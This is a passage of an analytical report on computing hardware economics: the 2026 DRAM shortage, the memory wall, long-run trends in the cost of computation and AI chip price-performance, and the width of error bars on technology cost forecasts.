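| First half of 2010 | $23 | 2-gigabyte module, contract price |
| November 2010 | $12.50 | the same |
| About 2016 | $3 | 16-gigabit chips |
| 2018 | $8 | server modules, at their peak |
| 2023–2024 | $3 | 16-gigabit chips |
| October 2025 | $4.35 | 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, contract price |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $15 | average of all DRAM |
| September 2026 | $24 | 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, contract price |

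The 2010 figures come from *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article. It lists a "2Gb" product at $46.50, a price that makes sense only for a 2-gigabyte module. "Gb" normally means gigabits, but 2 gigabits at that price would work out to $186 a gigabyte.

From 2010 to 2020 the price fell by between 2.5-fold and eightfold. The range is wide because the price nearly halved within 2010, and because 16-gigabit chips cost from $3 to almost $5 a gigabyte between 2016 and 2024. Even an eightfold fall is only a quarter of the fall the old trend would have produced. From 2016 to 2026 the price rose fivefold.

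Experts disagree about how much the cost per byte fell in the decade before the shortage. Dayo and colleagues say that it had been flat for over a decade. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis say that it fell by an order of magnitude in ten years, but the prices they report, about $3 a gigabyte in both 2016 and 2024, better support the claim that it was flat. The price fell a lot between 2010 and 2016, so the choice of starting year probably explains most of the disagreement.

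### The shortage of 2026

TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, citing the market research firm Counterpoint, reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was just under $200 billion, 369 percent higher than a year earlier. Shipments measured in bits rose only about 4 percent, so the average price per bit was about 4.5 times as high (4.69 / 1.04).

That calculation assumes both figures compare the same two quarters. TechRadar says shipments rose 4 percent "in the quarter", which could mean since the previous quarter. If shipments had grown 20 percent over the year, the price would have risen 3.9-fold. Other evidence supports an increase of about this size. TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) put revenue a year earlier at $41.4 billion, which gives a 4.8-fold increase. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose 5.5-fold between October 2025 and September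 2026.

A shortage caused the price rise, not a step backwards in technology. If chips had become 4.5 times more expensive to make, the makers' profits wouldn't have risen much. But Samsung, SK hynix and Micron all reported record profits, and Samsung alone made about $80 billion in operating profit in three months. Density is also still improving, though slowly. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis report that Samsung's newest process gets about 70 percent more bits from each wafer than its "1a" process did.

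Demand from AI data centres caused most of the increase. AI processors use HBM, and an HBM chip takes up about twice as much silicon as an ordinary DRAM chip of the same capacity, so a factory that switches to HBM makes about half as many bits. AI companies have also been buying ordinary memory for the servers that run AI agents. ICT Business' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that HBM was cheaper in the second quarter than a year earlier, while the price of ordinary DRAM surged.

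Memory has gone through cycles of shortage and oversupply before. New factories take years to build, so a sudden rise in demand pushes up prices. Every maker then expands, and the new supply arrives at the same time. In the shortage of 1993 and 1994, manufacturers earned gross margins well above 50 percent. They announced about 50 new factories in 1995 and 1996, and prices fell by more than 60 percent.

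Slow technical progress makes a shortage last longer. A 4.5-fold price increase equals 2.2 doublings. When density doubled every 18 months, falling production costs could have offset that in a little over three years. At one doubling per decade, it would take 22 years, so buyers now have to wait for new factories or weaker demand.

A forecast made in 2016 that assumed prices would keep falling 32-fold per decade would have put a gigabyte at about 9 cents in 2026. The actual average was about 160 times higher. If the price had stayed at its 2016 level, it would have been 32 times higher than forecast, and the shortage accounts for the remaining factor of five. The technical slowdown was by far the larger cause of the error, even in the middle of the worst shortage in decades.

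Alongside Counterpoint's figures, suppliers warned that the shortage would last into 2028 and beyond. Amir (2026), in *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028*, reported a similar date from Samsung in August. Suppliers benefit from such warnings because worried customers accept higher prices. Earlier booms usually peaked within one or two years.

Buyers' behaviour is better evidence, because buyers lose money if they are wrong. Han (2026) reports in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* that AI and cloud companies are signing three- to five-year contracts. However, price increases have started to slow. In *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, Han (2026) attributes the continuing shortage partly to makers restricting shipments, and cites industry sources who expect supply to shrink by 30 to 50 percent for two or three quarters. TrendForce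 expects contract prices to rise another 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter, while the chairman of the memory company Transcend expects them to level off.

### The memory wall

The memory wall is the growing gap between how fast processors calculate and how fast memory supplies them with data. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured this gap for 102 Nvidia GPUs released between the mid-2000s and 2025. They fitted exponential curves to calculation speed and to memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory can deliver per second. They did this both for all the GPUs and for only the fastest one of each year.

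| Quantity | Doubling time, all GPUs | Doubling time, fastest each year |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic speed | 1.43 years | 1.32 years |
| Memory capacity | 3.29 years | 2.66 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.41 years | 2.68 years |
| Price at release | 5.03 years | 3.39 years |
| Power | 15 years | 8.45 years |

For the fastest GPUs, 18 years at these rates multiplies arithmetic speed by about 12,000 and bandwidth by about 100. To use the processor fully, a program must therefore do over 100 times as many operations on each byte it fetches from memory as in 2007. The real change is about half that large, because Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit speeds for GPUs made before 2016, when Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, and 16-bit speeds for later ones. A 16-bit number has half as many bytes to fetch. The speeds are theoretical maximums, which real programs seldom reach.

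Whether the gap slows a program down depends on how often it uses each piece of data. Its speed can't exceed

the smaller of (peak speed) and (bandwidth × operations per byte).

Nvidia's H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but its memory delivers about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A program therefore needs to do roughly 295 operations for each byte it reads from memory to reach full speed.

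Multiplying two large matrices easily meets this requirement. If each has n rows and n columns, the multiplication takes 2n³ operations, and the processor must move three matrices of n² numbers, or 6n² bytes. That is n/3 operations per byte, so matrices larger than about 900 by 900 can keep the chip busy. Much of training consists of multiplications this large.

When a language model generates text for a single user, it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the processor has to read all of the model's parameters for each token. It uses each parameter for only one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte at two bytes per parameter. A model with 30 billion parameters fills 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes. Reading them takes 18 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.06, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99 percent of the time. A GPU with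 ten times the arithmetic speed and the same memory would generate text no faster.

Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so the processor reads each parameter once and uses it for all of them. But it also has to store intermediate results for every conversation in memory. If these take up a gigabyte per user, only 20 users fit in the remaining memory, and the arithmetic units still work at only about 5 percent of their peak. Both memory capacity and bandwidth then limit the system. Longer conversations make this worse, and Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the longest inputs AI models accept have grown 30-fold a year.

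High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrowed the gap between memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed but did not close it. Ordinary memory modules connect to the processor through a circuit board, which has room for only a few hundred connections per module. An HBM stack sits beside the processor and has 1,024 connections, rising to 2,048 in the next version. Nvidia's first data-centre GPU with HBM, in 2016, had more than twice the bandwidth of the best earlier model. Since then, the bandwidth of GPUs with HBM has grown by 27 percent a year, less than half the growth rate of arithmetic speed.

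Moving data also takes far more energy than calculating with it. Dayo and colleagues estimate that moving data takes about 2,000 femtojoules per bit from HBM and 10,000 from ordinary DRAM. Fetching one 16-bit number from HBM therefore uses about 45 times as much energy as an H100 needs for one operation at full speed. SRAM, the memory on the processor itself, needs only about 5 femtojoules per bit, but it has nearly stopped shrinking.

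HBM is also expensive. In 2024 it cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, and SemiAnalysis estimated that it made up at least half the cost of manufacturing an H100. Makers increase its capacity mainly by stacking more chips. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) reports that the industry's plans stop at 20 chips per stack because of cost and complexity. Stacks of 12 were already on sale in 2024, so going to 20 would less than double capacity unless the chips also become denser.

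Ordinary servers have the same problem in a milder form. *A Modern Primer on Processing in Memory* reports that the number of processor cores doubled every two years while DRAM capacity doubled every three. It says memory per core fell by about 30 percent every two years as a result, but those doubling rates give a fall of only 21 percent. The delay before data arrives has improved least. Patel and colleagues at ETH Zürich found that one of its main components fell by 2.7 percent a year before 2000 and 0.8 percent a year afterwards, with almost no improvement in the last decade. A forecast of AI performance based only on FLOP/s therefore assumes that programs can keep doing more computation on each byte.

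## How fast has the cost of computation fallen?

From 1945 to 2006, the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every 18 months on average, though a doubling took over three years in one decade and less than one year in the next. General-purpose processors have improved much more slowly since 2005. AI chips doubled their price-performance in low-precision arithmetic about every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, but they have improved very little in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

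### From hand calculation to the microprocessor

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) rates the speed of 253 devices, from the abacus to the personal computer. It starts from arithmetic because both a clerk and a microprocessor can do it. The unit is the speed of a person who takes 7 seconds to add two five-digit numbers by hand and 80 seconds to multiply them.

No single test works for the whole period, so he linked several. For machines built before about 1944 he used the time needed for an addition, and if a machine couldn't multiply, he assumed its operator multiplied by repeated addition. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, for example, a clerk with an adding machine finished in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. For computers up to about 1975 he used a formula that combines calculating speed with memory, word length and the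 time needed to read and write data. For later machines he used scores on standard sets of programs.

Errors could build up from one linked test to the next. To check, Nordhaus had a colleague time a 1.7 GHz Dell computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation by this direct comparison, and 410 billion times as fast by the linked tests. The two estimates agree very well, though the check covers only the simplest tasks.

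He calculated the cost by adding running expenses to the yearly cost of owning the machine, assuming 10 percent interest, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use a year. In 2006 dollars, a million standard calculations cost about $500 by hand and $0.00000000006 on a 2006 computer. The cost therefore fell by a factor of about seven trillion, or 43 halvings. The abstract gives a total gain of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion times, depending on the measure, while the main table gives 2 trillion for speed alone and 73 trillion for cost relative to wages.

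Nearly all of this happened after the Second World War. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were only about ten times as fast as a skilled clerk, and the statistical break in the trend falls in 1944. Nordhaus gives the rates as natural logarithms, which convert to these yearly changes:

| Period | Fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% (not clearly different from zero) | over 100 years |
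| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

The early data are poor. He found performance figures for 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable, and estimates for the same machine can differ threefold. But a threefold error couldn't create the break, because costs fell 90-fold in the decade after 1945.

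The slowdown from 1945 to 1985 is less certain than the breaks at either end. Each decade's rate is lower than the one before, but the changes are too small to be statistically clear. Nordhaus couldn't establish exactly when the slowdown happened or why.

### Is the curve itself accelerating?

The futurist Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that the doubling itself was speeding up. He plotted the instructions per second that $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 well-known machines of the twentieth century. The doubling time was three years between 1910 and 1950, two years between 1950 and 1966, and one year by the time he wrote. On a logarithmic chart, his points curved upward. They were closer to log N = a + e^(b + ct), where the growth rate itself grows exponentially, than to a straight line.

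Kurzweil explained the curve by five successive hardware technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each improved until it reached its limits, and then another replaced it. Growth sped up because engineers used each generation of computers to design the next, and because success attracted more money. Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and computing to continue with another technology. He also used the curve to predict when machines would become as powerful as the brain.

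Nordhaus's figures match this at the end of the century but not earlier. Doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950 would be a 10,000-fold gain, but his regression gives about 12-fold, nearly all of it after 1945. The doubling time should have shrunk from 1945 to 1985, but it roughly doubled.

The timing of the later acceleration also fits poorly with Kurzweil's explanation. Nordhaus points out that the gains of the previous three decades came from one basic technology, processors descended from the Intel 4004 of 1971. Growth was slow in the microprocessor's early years and sped up in the mid-1980s without a new kind of hardware.

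Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested the claim statistically on six long series covering the speed and cost of computing, data storage and data transmission. They could reject a single steady rate of doubling in all six, as Kurzweil had argued. But a model with two steady rates, one following the other, fitted about as well as a smooth acceleration. The two-rate model beat a curve with steadily shrinking doubling times in five of the six series on a score that penalises extra parameters. Kurzweil's formula did worse than that curve in four, but the differences between the three models were too small to establish which was best.

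If growth sped up only once, around 1945, a forecaster should extend the recent rate, but if growth is always speeding up, that rate is too low. Nagy and colleagues warn that a model with a single change in growth rate may also predict badly, because a trend that has changed once can change again.

### The slowdown after 2005

More recent data count against continuing acceleration. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022, using scores on standard programs and the prices of individual processors. They also analysed GPU prices, for which they used peak 32-bit speed. Their tables label the yearly rates as percentages, but the rates are changes in base-10 logarithms, so "8.1" means a fall of about 17 percent a year. Converted to doubling times of price-performance, they are:

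| Period | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | – |
| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years |

The 21-year doubling time is an average of four benchmarks with widely different results. After 2015, the cost of running many whole-number tasks at once still fell by 11 percent a year, while the cost of finishing a single task with fractional numbers as fast as possible rose by 15 percent a year. Without that last benchmark, the average doubling time is about eight years. Shortages after 2020 also pushed prices up, though Coyle and Hampton found that the slowdown had begun before then.

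They conclude that the fall in costs slowed only after the mid-2010s. But in their own CPU figures, the rate of decline had already halved after 2005, when clock speeds stopped rising. Their three indices that combine CPUs and GPUs also fell only about half as fast from 2005 to 2015 as from 2000 to 2005.

After 2015 the combined rate depends heavily on how much weight GPUs get. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much of the world's computing ran on GPUs, so they tried several assumptions. Price-performance took 16 years to double if the GPU share grew from 1 percent in 2006 to 5 percent, but only 3.6 years if it grew to 50 percent. A company that mostly trains neural networks has therefore seen much faster progress than one that mostly runs databases.

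### Does a new technology always come to the rescue?

Defenders of Kurzweil's curve argue that each such slowdown is limited to a single technology. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a trend fitted to a short recent period captures only one technology, whose progress starts slowly, accelerates and then flattens. The next technology, it argues, restores the long-run curve. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (Jurvetson, 2023) extends Kurzweil's chart by moving from CPUs to GPUs and then to custom AI chips.

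The record partly supports Kurzweil's claim that new technologies restore growth when old ones slow. The slow decade before 1985 preceded the fastest one on record, and GPUs kept improving after CPUs had nearly stopped. But Kurzweil also claims that each new technology improves faster than the last, which would shorten the doubling time. Jurvetson's own summary is that price-performance has doubled every year for the past 35 years, which is ordinary exponential growth.

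The argument is also hard to prove wrong, because people decide which machines count as a new technology after seeing the data. GPUs are integrated circuits, made in the same factories as CPUs, so they belong to the fifth technology on Kurzweil's original list. Nagy and colleagues quote Jurvetson's own warning that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments".

A fit by eye to Kurzweil's curve in the LessWrong post gave a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023. The post projected that price-performance would be about 1,000 times higher by 2030, compared with ten times higher under ordinary exponential growth. A constant doubling time of 0.93 years would give only about 180-fold growth in seven years, so reaching 1,000-fold would require the doubling time to shrink to roughly half a year by 2030. When a commenter asked how the curve could produce such a number, the author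 answered that it was only a rough reading of the plot.

The post also claims that anyone who had extended an exponential trend at any time in the last century would have forecast too little, but this is true of only some starting dates. A forecast made in 1985 by extending the previous decade's rate to 2006 would have been too low by a factor of more than 10,000. But a forecast made the same way in 1955 for 1985 would have been about 33 times too high, and one that extended the CPU trend of 2000–2005 to 2022 would have been about 200 times too high.

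### Which machines belong on the chart?

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the selection of machines. Someone signing as "Hal" made this point in a 1999 mailing-list post about a similar chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec. The chart showed a wide band of good and bad machines in earlier decades, but only the top of that band by the 1990s, because competition had driven the bad ones off the market. A curve through the middle of the points therefore rises faster than a curve through the best machines.

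A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the best machine's price-performance doubles every two years. Suppose also that the average machine on the chart has a tenth of the best machine's price-performance in 1970, and that by 1995 the chart shows only the best machine. Over those 25 years, the best machine improves about 5,800-fold, but the chart's average rises about 58,000-fold, which looks like a doubling about every 1.6 years.

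The narrowing band can't fully explain the speed-up, though. Nagy and colleagues avoided that problem by using only machines that set a record when they appeared, and they still found that growth had sped up at some point.

Using only famous machines has its own problems. The tabulator used in the 1890 US census, one of the early machines on Kurzweil's chart, could count people in categories but couldn't subtract, multiply or divide, so any figure for its instructions per second is partly a guess. Mixing types of machine can also distort a trend. Nordhaus found that an IBM supercomputer listed in 2002 cost about 34 times as much per operation as a Dell personal computer of 2004. After allowing for two years of progress, the gap was about tenfold, or more than three doublings.

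Agreement between several studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of them share data. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four long-run estimates and found that two drew on Moravec's collection. The rate of improvement also depended on the unit. Since the 1940s, MIPS per dollar had grown tenfold about every five years (doubling every 1.5 years), but FLOP/s per dollar only every 7.7 years (doubling every 2.3 years).

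### AI chips since 2006

In 2022 the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. It measured performance as peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic, using 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Coyle and Hampton later split the same dataset at 2015, revealing a slowdown that the single rate doesn't show.

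The estimate also depended on which GPUs were included. The doubling time was 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs that researchers commonly used in machine learning, and 2.95 years for the GPU with the best price-performance in each month. Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate for machine learning partly reflected laboratories switching to better GPUs over time, not just improvements in the technology.

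A newer estimate by Epoch AI covers AI chips of all kinds. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI divided the total computing performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them, in constant dollars. Price-performance grew 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. At that rate, it doubled every 1.7 years, with a range of 1.4 to 2.3.

Price-performance rose 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year. Nvidia's H100 line gave about 25 percent more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than in early 2023, because its inflation-adjusted price fell. Epoch AI used a single price for every other chip and so missed any later discounts. In these figures, average price-performance therefore rose mainly when buyers moved to a new chip. Nvidia's Blackwell generation went from no sales in the third quarter of 2024 to 79 percent of spending at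 the end of 2025. Its two versions offered about 1.8 and 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar.

Export rules probably contributed to the flat period. By mid-2024 about a tenth of spending went to the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia made for China. It had about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Without the H20, overall performance per dollar would have risen about 15 percent between early 2023 and mid-2024, instead of about 6 percent.

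Three years with one change of generation are a weak basis for a long-run trend. The interval comes from resampling 12 quarterly figures, so it doesn't account for the chance that a future generation arrives late or offers less. Still, the period is a fair early test of the accelerating curve. At a doubling time of 0.93 years, price-performance would have grown almost eightfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, but it grew 2.5-fold.

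### How much of the gain comes from precision?

Epoch AI's two estimates use different units. The 2022 estimate counts 32-bit operations, while the newer one multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

How far the cost of computation has fallen depends on which operations are counted, as two Nvidia chips show. The Blackwell Ultra, sold as part of the GB300 from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the 2016 P100 after inflation, according to Epoch AI. The P100 could do 9.3 trillion 32-bit operations a second and about twice as many 16-bit ones. Epoch AI lists the Blackwell Ultra at 80 trillion a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 2,500 trillion in 16-bit arithmetic on its tensor cores, which are circuits built only for multiplying matrices.

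| What is compared | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar | Doubling time per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit on both chips | 8.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 15 years |
| 16-bit on both chips | 134-fold | 24-fold | 2.0 years |
| Operations × bits | about 200-fold | 37-fold | 1.8 years |
| 32-bit on the P100, 16-bit on the Blackwell Ultra | 269-fold | 49-fold | 1.7 years |

The same two chips give a doubling time of 15 years or 1.7 years, depending on which row is used. Lower precision alone accounts for a factor of two in the last row, since the gain is 24-fold if both chips use 16-bit numbers. The much larger difference between the first two rows arose because Nvidia used most of the new transistors for tensor cores, which are fast partly because they use short numbers. Over nine years, computation per dollar rose very little for a physicist whose simulation needs full 32-bit precision, but more than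 20-fold for someone training a neural network.

Across many chips the effect is smaller but still large. Epoch AI finds that 16-bit tensor arithmetic is on average 11 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and that new number formats and tensor cores together account for about half of the improvement since their introduction. Not counting these gains, Epoch AI finds that speed in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic has doubled every 2.3 years.

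A member of the team behind the 2022 estimate later commented on *Trends in GPU price-performance* that 32-bit speed was the wrong measure, that the team had known this at the time, and that the effective growth of computing was probably faster than Moore's law. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) still uses 32-bit speed, but notes that AI training usually runs faster than its chart implies.

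Gains from lowering precision can't continue for long, however. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. A trend line that includes these gains will overstate future growth unless chipmakers find another source of improvement.

### Peak speed and actual output

Nearly all these estimates use the maximum speed on a chip's specification sheet, but even that number can have two values. Epoch AI states that the H100 is 59 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 32-bit, but the speeds in its table give a ratio of 30. The higher figure probably comes from a mode that doubles the chip's speed by skipping half the numbers because they are zero. Nvidia advertises this speed, but most programs can't use it. The LessWrong post used the doubled figures for the H100, which moved that chip up the curve by one doubling.

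Actual output per dollar depends on the job as well as the chip. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* measures the cost of generating text with a large language model. When each user received 63 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.13 on Nvidia's B200 and $0.06 on a GB300 system, which connects 72 chips. At 141 tokens a second, SemiAnalysis puts the B200's cost at $0.77, about six times as much. A GB200 system, which also connects 72 chips, was only 9 percent cheaper at that speed.

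Performance on everyday programs sometimes grows more slowly than an index of computing performance. Nordhaus found that from 1992 to 2002, performance per dollar grew 68 percent a year on a test based on office programs, compared with 86 percent in his own index. Two such tests can also give different results for the same machines. For 30 computers sold within 11 months of each other, one test showed improvement of 27 percent a year and another showed 46 percent.

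### Whose price?

The price of a chip includes the seller's profit, which can change even when the technology doesn't. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that Nvidia earns a gross margin of about 80 percent on each B200, which implies a price of about $32,000. If competition cut the margin to 50 percent, the price would fall to $12,800 and price-performance would rise 2.5-fold. At the recent rate of progress, a gain that large takes more than two years. The true margin is probably lower, because Epoch AI left out research costs and Nvidia sells most of these chips inside larger systems.

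Profit margins also distort comparisons between companies. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. But Google makes the TPU for its own use, so Epoch AI priced it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's profit. If Nvidia's margin on the GB300 is close to 80 percent, the GB300 would offer more performance per dollar than the TPU at production cost.

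Epoch AI attributes less than 15 percent of the B200's production cost to its logic chips and nearly half to its high-bandwidth memory. Cheaper logic can therefore lower the total only slightly, and reducing the cost of AI computing depends increasingly on cheaper memory.

The cost of computation has fallen even more slowly when measured by the price of a whole computer. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, while the Dell computer containing it cost $809. The rest of the price covered disks, software, assembly and other items that weren't getting cheaper nearly as fast. This is one reason official price indices for computers have fallen much more slowly than Nordhaus's cost of computation. His estimates include running costs, but Epoch AI's price-performance figures for AI chips leave out electricity, cooling and buildings. If those costs fall more slowly than chip prices, the full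 cost of computation will fall more slowly than the chip figures imply.

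## How wide should the error bars on such a forecast be?

For a technology that improves quickly, the error bars should be very wide. If DRAM prices kept behaving as they did over 37 years of records, a ten-year forecast would center on a 90-fold fall, with a 95 percent range from about fourfold to about 2,000-fold. The actual price change from 2016 to 2026 was far outside that range. The forecasting formula allows for chance variation but assumes that the average rate of improvement stays the same.

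### Shocks that stay

Forecasters often fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and extend it. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. If a shortage doubles the price this year, their forecast for next year barely changes.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

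Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, μ is the drift (the average yearly change) and n(t) is a random shock. The volatility, K, is the typical size of the shocks. Each year's change starts from the previous year's actual cost, so a doubled cost stays doubled unless later shocks reverse it. This model's forecasts were more accurate on average than those from a straight line, especially over short periods.

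Farmer and Lafond forecast costs by starting from the latest cost and extending the average yearly change of the last m years. That average depends only on the first and last costs, because the ones in between cancel out, so an unusual cost at either end can distort the forecast.

For a forecast t years ahead, the expected squared error, divided by K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (t + t²/m).

The first term in the second bracket, t, comes from future shocks. Their variances add up, so the typical error they cause grows with the square root of time. This error would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

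The second term, t²/m, comes from not knowing the drift. An estimate from m yearly changes is typically wrong by K/√m, and that error is added again for each year of the forecast, so the total grows in proportion to time. The two terms are equal when t = m, so when a forecast reaches further ahead than its data go back, most of the expected error comes from the estimate of the drift.

The factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) accounts for the volatility also being an estimate. This factor doubles the expected squared error when m is 5 but adds only 12 percent when m is 20. Because the volatility is estimated, the errors follow Student's t distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability than the normal distribution does.

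### Thousands of forecasts from the past

Farmer and Lafond began with cost records for 66 technologies, including DRAM, hard disks, beer and polystyrene. They dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement and tested the formula on the other 53 using hindcasts, which are forecasts made from past data only and then checked against what happened. For each possible starting year, they used the last five yearly changes to forecast every later year on record. This produced 8,212 hindcasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that errors for milk and DRAM could be compared on the same scale.

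The errors grew with time about as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attributed this to shocks that carry over from one year to the next, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. They wrote each shock as

n(t) = v(t) + θ × v(t − 1),

where v is a fresh random shock each year and θ is the share of last year's that carries over. With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the real ones well from one to 20 years ahead, and the distribution of errors passed a statistical test. With θ at zero, the model failed clearly. For long forecasts, the higher value makes the error bars about 1.4 times as wide on a logarithmic scale.

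This is a good result for such a simple model, but θ may not measure what it is supposed to. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it matched the errors. When they estimated θ from each technology's own record, the average was only about 0.25, and the model failed the test with that value. Perhaps the drift itself changed in some technologies, and a high θ makes up for this by widening every interval. Most of the records are too short to show whether this is the case. Progress also tended to be slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years, although there were fewer data for these.

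### A ten-year forecast for DRAM

In the same dataset, DRAM has a drift of −0.45 a year and a volatility of 0.38. The price fell by 36 percent in a typical year, and by 7 to 56 percent in about two-thirds of years.

Suppose a forecaster has 20 yearly changes with these values and looks ten years ahead, ignoring any carry-over between shocks:

1. The median forecast is a fall by a factor of e^(0.45 × 10) = e^4.5, or 90.
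2. The second bracket of the formula is 10 + 10²/20 = 15, so the standard error of the logarithm is 0.38 × √15 = 1.47.
3. Student's distribution with 19 degrees of freedom puts the 95 percent limits 2.09 standard errors from the median, which is 3.08 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of 22.
4. The range therefore runs from 90 / 22, or about fourfold, to 90 × 22, or about 2,000-fold.

The same calculation gives the other ranges:

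| Years ahead | Median fall | 95% range, no carry-over | 95% range, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.4-fold rise to 3.5-fold fall | about the same |
| 5 | 9.5-fold | 1.3-fold to 69-fold fall | 1.4-fold rise to 130-fold fall |
| 10 | 90-fold | 4-fold to 2,000-fold fall | 1.4-fold to 5,600-fold fall |
| 20 | 8,100-fold | 53-fold to 1.2 million-fold fall | 9-fold to 7.4 million-fold fall |

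More data would narrow the error bars only a little. Even if the drift and volatility were known exactly, the ten-year range without carry-over would still run from about 8-fold to 950-fold.

These ranges look less extreme when expressed as years of progress. At a drift of 0.45 a year, an error of 3.08 equals about seven years. So after ten years, the price could be at the level the forecaster expected after three years, or after 17. The Bio Anchors report of 2020, which used computing trends to forecast advanced AI, extended its hardware trend without such a range.

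### What happened to DRAM prices

From 2010 to 2020, the price of DRAM fell by between 2.5-fold and eightfold, depending on which 2010 price is used. Both ten-year ranges include an eightfold fall, but only the wider one includes a 2.5-fold fall. Even a 2.5-fold fall wouldn't refute the model on its own, because about one outcome in 20 should fall outside a 95 percent range.

The fivefold price rise from 2016 to 2026 is much harder to explain by chance, because it is more than four standard errors from the median. If the model and its DRAM figures were right, a result at least this bad would happen less than once in 3,000 forecasts, or about once in 300 with θ at 0.63. Even if there had been no shortage in 2026 and the price had stayed at its 2016 level, it would have been outside both ranges, though only just outside the wider one.

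The forecast for hard disks missed too. In Farmer and Lafond's 20 years of data, disks have a drift of −0.58 and a volatility of 0.32. For the 13 years from 2009 to 2022, the smallest price fall in the 95 percent range is 81-fold, or 27-fold with θ at 0.63. The prices Backblaze paid fell only eightfold.

Misses this large mean that the old drift no longer applied. The physical cause is fairly clear for DRAM, whose capacitors had become so hard to make that smaller cells no longer cost less. A forecaster could have allowed for that only by considering how the cells are made or by giving some probability to a change in the trend.

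Forecasters can adapt to such a change by using only recent data, but this makes the error bars much wider. From 2010 to 2016, the price of DRAM fell at a rate of 0.24 to 0.34 a year. With only those six yearly changes and a volatility of 0.38, the 95 percent range for 2026 would have run from at least a fivefold rise to a fall of more than 1,000-fold. The actual change in price was within that range, but the range would have been too wide to help anyone plan a data centre.

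A random walk also works badly during shortages. A forecast made now would start from the price in late 2026 and treat the whole increase as permanent, although prices fell steeply after the shortage of the mid-1990s. A straight line would remove the increase, but it would also return prices to the old trend, which ended years ago. Forecasters do better to estimate the shortage and the long-run trend separately.

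### Wright's law

Moore's law, in the general form that Farmer and Lafond test, makes cost depend on time. Wright's law makes it depend on experience, measured by the total number of units ever produced. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 after studying the cost of building planes. If x is cumulative production, then

cost = B × x^(−w),

where B and w are constants. Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage. The usual explanation is that workers and engineers learn by making things, though research and larger factories could produce the same pattern.

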